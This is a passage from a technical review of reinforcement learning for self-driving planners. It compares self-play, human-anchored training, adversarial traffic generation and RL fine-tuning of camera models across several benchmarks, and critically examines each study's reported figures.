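PDM-Closed had an at-fault rate of only 3.1 per cent in log replay, which suggests that a planner can avoid most of these crashes. However, this was partly because it made less progress, reaching its goal in 21 per cent of the scenes, against 64 per cent for the PPO planner. For every 100 goals reached, PDM-Closed had about 15 at-fault collisions and the PPO planner 33, so the rule-based planner was still safer, but by a factor of two instead of seven.

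SMART traffic is probably a better guide to how the planner would perform among human drivers, because its cars react and move more like recorded humans. On a measure of realism where the recordings score 0.80, SMART scores 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the PPO policy 0.64. The planner's collision rate in SMART traffic was about nine times its rate among copies. But SMART is far from a perfect stand-in for people, since it left the road in about 4 to 7 per cent of Interactive1k scenes, depending on the traffic, when it drove the tested car.

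The PPO planner was still useful among unfamiliar drivers. On Interactive1k, it scored higher than PDM-Closed, SMART and a plain IDM planner in all eight kinds of traffic, mainly because it got through crowded scenes where the others stopped making progress. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which require less negotiation, PDM-Closed scored higher than the PPO planner in every kind of traffic. A policy that overfits to copies of itself can therefore still outperform the alternatives, but its self-play results are a poor forecast of its results with other drivers.

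*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did not test Gigaflow. Its finding applies to self-play with one fixed reward, and Gigaflow uses reward conditioning specifically to avoid this. In a later, indirect test, *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward-conditioned policy for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's own recipe. In its normal setting, the policy scored 55.7 in log replay, up from the fixed-reward planner's 38.8, and 59.0 in SMART traffic, up from 48.5. In IDM traffic it scored 49.0, only slightly above the earlier 46.7.

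Some of this improvement comes from smoother driving, since the new policy's reward included comfort and lane keeping, which the benchmark also scores. But at-fault collisions also fell, from an average of 5.5 per cent to 3.8 per cent across the eight kinds of traffic. The richer reward alone had not narrowed the collision gap, so training among varied drivers probably explains most of this drop. The policy's training still differed from Gigaflow's, which also included impaired drivers and ran for about ten times as many steps.

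### Using rules until they fail

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also proposes a remedy, a hybrid called PDM+PPO. At each step, PDM-Closed generates its usual 15 ways of following the lane and scores them. The car carries out the best one if its score is above zero. If every option would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the PPO policy takes over.

The hybrid simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction, and picks the one with the best result. Simulating more than one second ahead gradually lowered the score in crowded scenes. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that other road users don't react, which makes the car too hesitant in longer forecasts.

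In IDM traffic, the hybrid cut the at-fault collision rate from the PPO planner's 4.0 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the score rose only from 46.7 to 48.5 because the hybrid also reached fewer goals. The collision rate fell from 4.6 to 2.9 per cent in SMART traffic and from 21.2 to 14.6 per cent in log replay. The proportional reduction was largest among IDM cars, whose steady lane following suits the hybrid's simple forecasts, and smallest among recorded human drivers.

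The hybrid also picks its fallback actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula. This is a legitimate way to build a planner, but it gives the hybrid a scoring advantage over planners that learned from a different reward. On nuPlan the simulator was too slow for these trial runs, so the hybrid used the policy's most probable action. It still scored 92.5 on Val14, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 67.2 for the PPO policy alone. On interPlan's 80 designed scenes, the hybrid scored 43.2, only about a point more than either of its parts alone.

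The hybrid's collision results on interPlan are more encouraging. It scored 97.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 91.3 for PDM-Closed and 90.0 for PPO, or about two collisions in 80 scenes instead of seven or eight. The difference is uncertain with so few scenes, but it is consistent with the rules and the policy failing in different situations.

### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues address the choice of convention directly. Their method, spiced self-play, first trains a small network by behaviour cloning on a few recordings of human driving. This network is called the anchor. A new policy then learns by self-play, with +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and with a penalty for departing from the anchor's habits:

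training loss = PPO loss + 0.075 × average KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the anchor would wait at the parked van 90 per cent of the time and the policy 10 per cent, the divergence is about 1.76. If their probabilities are the same, it is zero. Two conventions that earn the same reward no longer score equally once the penalty is included, so even a small penalty can lead the policy to adopt the human convention. The method applies the penalty in situations that the policy's own driving leads to, just as DAgger collects expert corrections in such situations.

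The anchor, which supplies the policy's human driving habits, drives badly on its own. Trained on 30 minutes of human data (200 recordings of nine seconds each), it reached its goal safely in only 37 per cent of test scenes in log replay. The finished policy did so in 97 per cent after 20 billion steps of self-play RL, which took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new Waymo scenes with log replay. Spiced self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 0.7 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for ordinary self-play and 1.6 per cent for a version of SMART trained on the whole Waymo training set. (Cornelisse and colleagues define fault more narrowly than BehaviorBench, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.) The rate was 0.6 per cent with three hours of human data and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours, so more data brought no clear benefit.

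The spiced policy also drove less hastily, taking 64 steps on average to reach its goals, compared with 38 for ordinary self-play. The difference arises because discounted rewards favor arriving as soon as possible, and the anchor counteracts this. In the researchers' videos, the spiced policy keeps longer gaps and gives way at junctions.

The spiced policy's collisions were apparently milder too. Cornelisse and colleagues report that 23 per cent of at-fault crashes under ordinary self-play changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, against 2 per cent under the spiced policy. However, the average speed change they give for ordinary self-play, 2.1 metres per second, is too low to fit the shares of crashes they report above each threshold. A reduction in severity is plausible, but the exact figures need checking.

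The spiced policy collided less often than ordinary self-play but left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared with 0.6 per cent. As a result, the two policies completed almost the same share of scenes safely, at 96.8 per cent for the spiced policy and 96.7 per cent for ordinary self-play. Hitting another road user is usually worse than clipping a kerb, so the trade-off may be worthwhile, but the figure of "three times fewer collisions" leaves out the increase in road departures.

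Log replay may favour the spiced policy because it stayed much closer to the recorded car's movements, with an average error along the road of 5.6 metres instead of 13.3. A car that moves at the original driver's pace tends to stay out of the way of the original traffic, even if it can't negotiate with other drivers. Tests with IDM cars, which react to a vehicle ahead, help to show whether the policy handles other drivers better or only follows the recording more closely.

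The table gives at-fault collision rates for the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. It also shows how those rates differ with the number of recorded scenes from which the simulator took its maps, starting positions and goals during self-play.

| Training scenes | Self-play, log replay | Self-play, IDM | Spiced with 30 min, log replay | Spiced with 30 min, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 42.8% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
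| 100 | 29.9% | 28.9% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.8% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

With 10,000 or more training scenes, the human data cut collisions in log replay by over 40 per cent. In IDM traffic, one rate got slightly worse and the other slightly better. The stated uncertainty is about 0.4 points, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because each policy drove the same 200 scenes ten times. The human data therefore made the policy better suited to recorded Waymo drivers, who were the source of that data, but there is little sign that the policy became better at handling other drivers in general.

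Variety in the scenes mattered far more than the human data. Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut ordinary self-play's collisions in log replay by a factor of 11. The "30 minutes of human data" includes only the recordings that the anchor imitated. The best policies also used maps, starting positions and goals from 50,000 recordings, or 125 hours of traffic. This data is easier to use than demonstrations, but collecting it still requires recording real traffic.

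The same group credits an earlier system, SPACeR, with showing that self-play can produce human-like driving when the policy is kept close to a large imitation model. SPACeR used SMART, trained on all 500,000 Waymo scenes, as that model and ran self-play for a billion steps. During training, its pedestrians and cyclists replayed human recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the imitation model and how much from practising around recorded people. To avoid this problem, they had the policy control every road user.

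### Going back to before the mistake

A policy can fail without crashing if it waits forever at the parked van. This was the main weakness of the reward-conditioned policy that Wei and colleagues started from. Across the eight kinds of traffic on Interactive1k, it ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of drives and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent. Its mistake often came well before the end of the drive, when it missed a usable gap.

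The CounterPlay method finds failed drives during self-play and goes back to an earlier moment in each. It chooses that moment using the policy's running estimate of future reward. It finds the highest estimate in the last few seconds before the failure, then takes the latest stored moment when the estimate was at or above the midpoint between that peak and its value at the failure. The simulator restores the scene, and the policy tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react.

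A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle newly crashes or leaves the road, or does so earlier than in the original version. The simulator then runs the best retry again with fresh randomness to rule out luck. Finally, the policy learns to reproduce the successful behaviour in its normal setting. About 41 per cent of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88 per cent of those passed the second run.

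A billion extra steps of CounterPlay, equal to 1 per cent of the original training, raised the average score on Interactive1k from 58.5 to 66.6, while the same number of steps of ordinary self-play raised it only to 58.7. CounterPlay solved 46 per cent of the drives that had previously run out of time, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary self-play. CounterPlay therefore uses the simulator efficiently, and the results confirm that more ordinary self-play does little to fix the remaining failures.

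Most of CounterPlay's higher score came from hesitating less. It reduced at-fault collisions from 3.75 to 2.57 per cent, but ordinary self-play reduced them further, to 2.17 per cent. CounterPlay also failed in about 5 per cent of the drives that the original policy had completed.

Setting the original policy to drive aggressively would have raised its score to 69.9, but with an at-fault rate of 4.4 per cent. When Wei and colleagues set the policy trained with CounterPlay halfway between normal and aggressive, it scored 73.6 with an at-fault rate of 1.8 per cent, against 2.8 per cent for ordinary extra training in the same setting. So CounterPlay seems to teach the policy when to be assertive. But the policy learned this entirely from drivers that were versions of itself, and human drivers may not leave the same gaps.

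### Drivers with a reward for causing confusion

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, tried to make the copies harder for other drivers to deal with. In each training episode, half of the drivers pursue their goals as usual, while the other half, the probing drivers, earn an extra reward for making it harder for nearby drivers to decide what to do next.

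The researchers measure a driver's uncertainty by running its network five times, each time with a random selection of its connections switched off. They treat the network as uncertain if the five runs produce different actions or different predictions of how well the drive will turn out. A probing driver's extra reward is the average rise in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours since the previous step. If the reward were based on the level of uncertainty instead, a driver could collect it by staying close to cars that were already uncertain.

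Training begins with 750 million steps of ordinary driving, so the probing drivers are competent before they start to probe. In the test, every car drives normally. Marvi and colleagues trained a policy on Waymo scenes and then tested it, without further training, on nuPlan's Val14 and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded driving. Both tests used log replay.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary self-play | With probing drivers |
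|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14 | Score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| nuPlan Val14 | Collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | Score | 78.03% | 82.39% |
| Argoverse 2 | Collisions | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The scores rose but the collision rates hardly moved, and on Argoverse 2 the rate was slightly higher. The score is also hard to interpret. Marvi and colleagues define it as the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision, but a policy that collides in 9.5 per cent of drives can't complete 99 per cent of them without a collision. The clearest benefit was in how often the policy reached its goal, which rose from 98.3 to 99.2 per cent on nuPlan and from 89.3 to 93.1 per cent on Argoverse 2.

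The maps and recorded traffic were new to the policy, so the result is some evidence that training among awkward drivers improves transfer. It isn't evidence about negotiation, because the replayed cars never responded. In new Waymo scenes where copies of the policy drove all the cars and responded to one another, the collision rate was 2.25 per cent, against 1.92 per cent for ordinary self-play.

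The study also includes a policy labelled "GIGAFLOW*", which did worse than ordinary self-play in every test. This result should not count against Gigaflow, because the policy varied only three reward weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps, hundreds of times fewer than the original. It does suggest that reward conditioning is hard to learn with little training.

The uncertainty measure may prove more useful than the training method. When Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives by uncertainty, the most uncertain tenth failed 15 per cent of the time and the least uncertain tenth 1 per cent. A car could use such a signal to slow down before identifying the problem. But the researchers measured it with copies of the policy driving the other cars, in new scenes from the training dataset. A policy can also have low uncertainty when it is wrong about a driver who follows the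 opposite convention.

### A wider range of familiar drivers

BehaviorBench allows several of these remedies to be compared on the same scenes. The first column of scores below is for the traffic most like each planner's training traffic. That traffic consists of copies of the PPO policy for the first two planners and the mixture of driving styles for the other three. The fourth planner is an adaptation of spiced self-play by Wei and colleagues, who added a human anchor to their reward-conditioned policy for the last billion steps.

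| Planner | Training-like traffic | SMART | IDM | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward | 59.5 | 48.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM+PPO hybrid | 59.4 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 41.7 |
| Reward-conditioned PPO | 59.3 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| Reward-conditioned PPO with human anchor | 61.0 | 59.8 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Reward-conditioned PPO with CounterPlay | 67.3 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 63.5 |

Reward conditioning narrowed the gap the most. The fixed-reward policy lost 11 points when it moved from copies to SMART traffic, while the reward-conditioned one lost almost nothing. This comparison slightly overstates the reward-conditioned policy's advantage, because the mixture includes cautious cars that are harder to get past than PPO copies. CounterPlay then raised the scores in every kind of traffic. It narrowed the gap for IDM cars from about 10 points to 8, but left the gap for log replay at about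 4. The human anchor helped slightly in SMART traffic and made the policy worse among IDM cars.

On this evidence, the remedies mostly widen the range of drivers that a policy can cope with, and the improvement is large for traffic that resembles recorded humans. But a policy still does best among the kinds of driver it trained with. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same when they trained policies directly against log replay. These policies had the lowest at-fault rate of all in log replay, at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but a higher rate among copies of themselves, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

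The eight kinds of traffic are also less varied than they seem, since four come from one network. None of the studies tested the policy with a person who could respond to it, for example by flashing their headlights at the parked van or losing patience. BehaviorBench doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so none of its drivers can run a red light.

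## Does reinforcement learning improve results on rare and hostile scenarios?

The simulated drivers in BehaviorBench can be awkward, but they are not rewarded for making the tested car crash. Adversarial training adds an attacker, a program that is rewarded for doing so. It alters the traffic until the driving policy fails, and the policy then learns from the failure. This makes dangerous encounters common in training, but the policy may learn to handle only that attacker's methods, so a convincing test needs a different attacker.

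### One round against an attacker

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0, which starts from recorded Waymo traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. Its objective is:

maximise over θ [ minimise over ψ J(π_θ, P_ψ) ]

Here θ is the policy's parameters, ψ is the attacker's parameters, P_ψ describes how traffic moves under that attacker, and J is the policy's expected return. Training adjusts ψ to produce the traffic that lowers J the most, and adjusts θ to maximise J in that traffic. This objective maximises return in the worst case, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average return over many settings.

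ADV-0 starts with a model that generates plausible paths and penalises the attacker for moving far from that model. Without some limit, the attacker could win by steering every other car straight at the one the policy controls.

Suppose the tested car is driving along a main road with another car in the next lane. The attacker proposes three paths for the other car, which could stay in its lane, merge with plenty of room, or cut in close and brake. ADV-0 estimates the policy's return against each path by comparing it with the policy's own recent paths through the same scene, which is much faster than simulating all three. In this example, the estimates are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented figures). ADV-0 picks a path with a probability proportional to exp(−return/τ). With τ = 0.1, the close cut-in has a 95 per cent chance of being picked and the merge with plenty of room has a 5 per cent chance.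 With τ = 5, the three paths are almost equally likely. The simulator plays the chosen path, the policy drives, and an ordinary RL algorithm updates the policy.

ADV-0 also trains the attacker. It compares pairs of proposed paths and adjusts the attacker to make the more damaging path in each pair more probable. Once the policy can handle close cut-ins, they no longer reduce its return much, and the attacker shifts towards other paths. Many earlier attackers were designed only to cause collisions. ADV-0's attacker is designed to lower the whole return, so paths that make the car stall at a junction or leave the road can also count as damaging.

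Setting τ to 0.1 produced the best policies. Always choosing the most damaging path worked less well, probably because the attacks were too strong for the policy early in training. With τ = 5, the attacks were so diluted that the method was little better than random variation.

### Testing with a different attacker

The researchers trained policies with six RL algorithms, five times each, and tested them against several attackers. CAT is an earlier adversarial method designed to cause collisions, and the heuristic attacks follow a rule of thumb. SAGE is another attack generator, unrelated to the SAGE-RL method described below. The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms.

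| Test traffic | Trained on recordings only | Trained on heuristic attacks | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, no attack | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Heuristic attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

None of these policies trained against SAGE, so the SAGE row is the clearest test of transfer. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed 22 per cent less often against SAGE than policies trained on recordings alone. They also crashed less under CAT's attacks than policies trained with CAT itself, so they had evidently learned something more general than how to beat one attacker.

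The policies may still have learned something fairly narrow, because all the attackers work in a similar way. Each one takes a recorded Waymo scene and changes how another road user moves through it. Even an unfamiliar attacker therefore presents the policy with a familiar kind of event, such as another car cutting in. No attacker in the comparison could add an object to the scene, such as a ladder in the road.

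The policies were also weak at ordinary driving. Even the best group crashed in 16 per cent of ordinary recorded scenes, whereas Charraut and colleagues' best policy completed 97.4 per cent of scenes from the same dataset. The simulators and rules differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the policies clearly had a lot of room to improve outside rare events. A policy that already drives well might gain less from adversarial training, or might gain only in the hostile scenes.

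The researchers also tested the policies on dangerous scenes from the Waymo recordings, rather than scenes generated by an algorithm. They selected scenes in which road users came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, crossed the same point less than a second apart, braked hard or took unusual paths. Because they selected scenes by what the recordings showed, they didn't favour one policy by collecting another's failures. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained on recordings alone had a near-miss in 89.5 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83.0 per cent after CAT training and 63.5 per cent after ADV-0 training.

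This is better evidence of performance in real traffic than any result against a generated attack. However, a near-miss here means a close pass without a collision, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead, and the rate is only meaningful alongside a collision rate. The average shortest time to a collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds, which is reassuring, although a second is still very little.

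### A guarantee that promises very little

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also offers a mathematical argument that training against the attacker protects the policy in real traffic:

return in real traffic ≥ return under attack − [√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √D

γ is the discount factor, V_max is the highest value the policy can expect from any state, and D measures how far the attacker's paths diverge from those of the original traffic model. With a typical γ of 0.99, the factor in square brackets is about 140 times V_max. If D is as small as 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the formula subtracts 14 times V_max. The guaranteed return is then far below anything the policy would plausibly earn.

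The subtraction is smaller than V_max only if D is below about 0.00005, and an attacker that close to ordinary traffic would hardly be hostile. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the learned traffic model, which is doubtful for rare and hostile events. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on its experiments.

### SAGE-RL calls in an expert

Hu and colleagues also train a policy in hostile versions of Waymo scenes, but their method, SAGE-RL, lets an expert take over when the policy is in trouble. A learned model predicts what will happen over the next few steps, and the method turns its predictions into a number called fear:

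fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

If fear exceeds a threshold, the expert drives for a short time, and the policy later learns to copy the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the model's recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. For example, with β at 0.5, a 30 per cent chance of a crash and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a fear of 0.4. The expert would take over if the threshold were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5.

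The table shows results on 100 scenes held out from training, without expert help. SAC and TD3 are standard RL algorithms, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns to predict danger.

| Policy | Success, normal traffic | Success, hostile traffic | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 46.8% | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 44.0% | 20.6% | 46.6% |
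| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 63.8% | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8% | 13.2% |

Hostile traffic made every method worse. SAGE-RL declined the least, but its collision rate still rose by half. Hu and colleagues describe only one way of generating hostile traffic, with no separate attacker for the test, so the test appears to cover new scenes with a familiar attacker. That is a weaker test than the one reported in the SAGE row of the ADV-0 study.

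SAGE-RL also had a tutor during training, while SAC and TD3 did not. The tutor in these scenes was an RL policy that Hu and colleagues had trained separately. They give no score for the tutor driving by itself, so it's hard to tell how much of SAGE-RL's performance comes from the fear signal and how much from having a good driver to copy.

Another of their experiments has a more serious version of the same problem. The policies trained on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to a different route with buses, fire engines and ambulances. Ordinary RL got noticeably worse after the switch, while SAGE-RL got only slightly worse and recovered faster. But SAGE-RL adapted with help from an expert policy that had already trained on the second route.

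### The hidden pedestrian again

In Hu and colleagues' hardest test, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. The baseline policy, trained with a standard RL algorithm called D3QN, kept hitting the pedestrian even after long practice. SAGE-RL also had trouble early on but became progressively safer. Its expert for this task had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, so people had in effect shown the policy how to handle this situation.

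The baseline's failure is the more informative result. The laser scan's poor view may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the failure, because SAGE-RL learned from the same scan. The more likely problem is that trial and error seldom gave the policy a good response to learn from.

SAGE-RL's success is little evidence of how it would handle other hazards. Both policies trained repeatedly on this pedestrian event, so it was familiar by the end. Hu and colleagues did not then test them on a different unexpected event.

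Hu and colleagues tested SAGE-RL on a small wheeled robot indoors, with obstacles that moved across its path. It reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for SAC and 70 for an imitation method related to DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner. Much of SAGE-RL's advantage over plain RL may therefore come from expert correction. The robot moved at less than half a metre per second, and the team had built a full-scale copy of its surroundings in a simulator, so the trials tested whether the method works on hardware more than how it handles surprises.

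Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal may be poorly calibrated in highly atypical scenarios. This is a serious limitation for edge cases, because a model that has never seen a flooded underpass could confidently predict a smooth drive through it, and the system would then not call on the expert.

### Adding RL to imitation

The other way to use RL on difficult scenes is to start from human driving and improve it. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) is the best-known early example. Zheng and colleagues describe it as training one policy on a weighted combination of behaviour cloning and RL. On easy roads, the two objectives mostly agree, because the human drove safely and the policy can copy the human. In a tight situation, copying can produce a path close to the human's that clips another car, and the reward then pushes the policy away from that path.

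Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied RL to a camera-based model in *RAD*. They first trained the model by imitation on 2,000 hours of recorded human driving. From those recordings, they picked 4,305 short clips of dense, risky traffic and rebuilt each one as a photorealistic 3D scene that the simulator could display from new positions. They trained the model with RL in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it on the other 337. Other road users replayed their recorded movements.

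The reward consisted entirely of penalties for hitting a moving or stationary object and for straying too far from the human driver's path or direction. Any of these errors also ended the drive. During this stage, Gao and colleagues alternated PPO updates with further imitation and varied the proportions.

| RL steps to imitation steps | Collision rate | Approximate number of test scenes |
|---|---|---|
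| Imitation only | 22.9% | 77 |
| 2 to 1 | 13.7% | 46 |
| 4 to 1 | 8.9% | 30 |
| 8 to 1 | 12.5% | 42 |
| RL only | 14.3% | 48 |

Imitation alone led to 77 collisions in 337 scenes, about 2.6 times as many as the best mixture's 30. Gao and colleagues report a factor of three, but they compared RAD with a different imitation model. RL without further imitation also reduced collisions, although the car then drifted further from the human path. With so few scenes, the differences among the three mixtures may partly be luck, but the gap between imitation alone and the best mixture is too large for luck to explain.

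This comparison nearly isolates the effect of RL, because the network and the recordings stay the same. But the RL steps took place in risky clips, while the imitation steps drew on the human recordings more generally. A model trained to imitate the risky clips just as intensively would show how much of the benefit came from the choice of clips.

In RAD's experiment, reinforcement learning needed a good deal of help from engineers, who built hints about how to correct mistakes into the training. If the car hit something ahead, the training raised the probability of slowing down, and if an obstacle was on the left, it raised the probability of steering right. Without these hints, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, slightly worse than with imitation alone. With the hints but without PPO's usual objective, it was 18.7 per cent, and with both it was 8.9 per cent.

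The test scenes came from the same collection of risky clips as the training scenes, so they were new but of a familiar type. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions render pedestrians poorly and struggle with low light, which makes them particularly unsuitable for scenes with pedestrians at night. The reward also discourages unusual evasive maneuvers, because a swerve that saved someone's life could end the drive with a penalty if it took the car too far from the recorded path.

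### RL without a simulator

Zheng and colleagues tried to do without a simulator. Their system, CoIRL-AD, learns a model of how a scene will change and uses it to predict the results of different plans. It trains an imitator and an RL policy side by side. At regular intervals it compares their scores and, if one is clearly ahead, copies some or all of its parameters to the other.

They compared this arrangement with simpler ways of using RL, starting each time from LAW, their imitation-trained baseline. The table gives the plans' average collision rate on nuScenes and average distance from the human path.

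| Training | Collision rate | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.22% | 0.66 m |
| RL alone | 4.93% | 6.55 m |
| Imitation first, then RL | 4.32% | 4.22 m |
| Both objectives added together | 0.23% | 0.76 m |
| Alternating steps | 0.28% | 0.68 m |
| Two policies without competition | 0.29% | 0.72 m |
| Two policies with competition | 0.18% | 0.63 m |

Five of the six ways of using RL led to more collisions than imitation alone. Training with imitation and then RL, the usual method for camera models, made collisions about 20 times more frequent. Zheng and colleagues explain that their scene model was trained only on good driving, so its predictions for bad driving were unreliable. The RL policy learned to prefer actions that the model wrongly rated highly. This problem wouldn't arise in a simulator that computes collisions correctly, and RAD's better results are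 consistent with that.

The successful version reduced collisions from 22 to 18 per 10,000 plans, a small benefit on mostly easy driving. The gain was larger when both models were trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. The average distance from the human path fell from 0.93 metres with LAW to 0.70 with CoIRL-AD, and the product of distance and collision rate fell by 77 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the improvement on the "long-tail" subsets, because those scenes were selected based on LAW's errors.

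RL's contribution is also hard to separate from imitation here because of the reward:

reward = (1 if no collision, otherwise 0) × exp(−distance from the expert's action)

A collision-free step that differs from the human driver's by one metre receives a reward of only 0.37 out of 1, so the RL policy learns to imitate the human without crashing. That's a sensible goal when no simulator is available, but it does little to encourage responses that the human driver didn't use.

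### Reasoning models on rare scenes

KITScenes LongTail is the most direct test of camera models on rare scenes. Its scores are 0 for a crash, up to 4 for a reasonable plan that ignores the instruction, and up to 10 for a path like the expert's.

Wagner and colleagues tested publicly released models without training them on the dataset. Four of the models reason before they plan, and the researchers also tested these without the reasoning.

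| Model | Mean score | Mean score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | n/a |
| UniAD | 3.29 | n/a |
| DMAD | 3.52 | n/a |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. This holds for three of the four, but AutoVLA scored below two of the standard models. Three models did slightly better when they didn't reason during the test (last column), which suggests that the reasoning itself helped little. Learning to reason may still have improved the models, even when they don't reason during the test. But they differ from the standard models in size and training data, and either could account for the higher scores.

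Results from some general-purpose models support that suspicion. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.18, ahead of UniAD, DMAD and AutoVLA, although neither had driving-specific training. Broad knowledge from other data seems to help a lot in unusual scenes.

Most mean scores lie between 3 and 5, which Wagner and colleagues take to mean that a typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction. That reading is a little generous, because a model that matched the expert in half the scenes and crashed in the other half would also average 5. The median score for both Alpamayo models and several others was 3.5, the default for a plan that matches no reference. Many of the plans were probably ones that the annotators hadn't anticipated, and the score doesn't show whether those were safe.

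The results also don't show whether RL helps. Wagner and colleagues group the models by whether they reason, and no two models in the comparison differ only in whether they had RL. Alpamayo 2's lead could come from RL, Nvidia's data, the size of the network or all of these.

### Waymo's long-tail benchmark

Fan and colleagues compiled several models' results on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset and marked which models used RL. Plans are scored based on human raters' judgements. The table lists the models that have a score on the official test set.

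| Model | RL | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| NativeDrive-C | No | 7.86 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | No | 7.74 |
| NoRD | Yes | 7.71 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| NaiveEMMA | No | 7.53 |

The four best models in this comparison didn't use RL. For comparison, the recorded human drivers scored 8.13, although on a different part of the dataset. The scores in the table span a third of a point, and ordinary design choices can change a score by a sizeable part of that. For example, Fan and colleagues gained 0.11 points without RL by adding a second way of producing the planned path.

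The table shows that a camera model can reach the top group on rare scenes without RL. It doesn't show that RL is useless, because AutoVLA and NoRD might have scored lower without it, and the table includes no version of either trained without RL. The table is also incomplete. Fan and colleagues take the human score from *Poutine* (2025), whose title credits RL with making end-to-end driving robust, but they don't list Poutine's own score.

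### Looking for a before and after

The cleanest way to measure RL's effect is to test the same model before and after the RL stage. Published results do this on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, but the two tests are often scored differently. For example, AutoVLA's post-RL score counts only the best of six plans.

For other models in Fan and colleagues' comparison, taking the best of six plans raised scores without any RL, by 4.6 points for DriveVLA-W0 and by 2.7 and 5.0 for the two versions of NativeDrive. ExploreVLA gained 5.2 points from RL and six attempts together, so the attempts could explain nearly all of its gain. AutoVLA rose by 11.6 points, more than any other model gained from the attempts alone. RL probably did help AutoVLA, though perhaps by only half of that rise, and its low starting score left more room to improve.

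The ADV-0 study continued training two imitation-trained planners, PlanTF and SMART, using RL against the attacker. On hostile scenes, the crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent for PlanTF and from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent for SMART, a useful reduction of about a quarter in each case. But the original planners had no further training, so the figures combine the effect of RL with the effect of practising on hostile scenes. Fine-tuning another copy of each planner to imitate safe responses to the same attacks would separate the two effects.

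Theodoridis and colleagues' test of ReCogDrive is still the closest to a clean comparison of how a model handles a sudden hazard before and after RL. ReCogDrive hardly reacted to a pedestrian in its lane in either case, but this was one model in one open-loop test. Developers of other camera models could add to this evidence fairly easily by releasing the version from just before the RL stage.

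## How can a policy score well and still learn the wrong rule?

ReCogDrive's benchmark score rose after RL, but the model still hardly reacted to a pedestrian in its lane. This can happen because training rewards a policy's actions, and different rules can produce the same actions. Suppose a policy stops at every red light in its simulator. It may have learned to stop for the red signal, for crossing traffic, or for stopped cars ahead. If the simulated junctions are always busy, all three rules earn the same reward, and no test at a busy junction can distinguish them. At an empty junction, only a policy that responds to the signal will stop.

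### Faulty rewards and faulty goals

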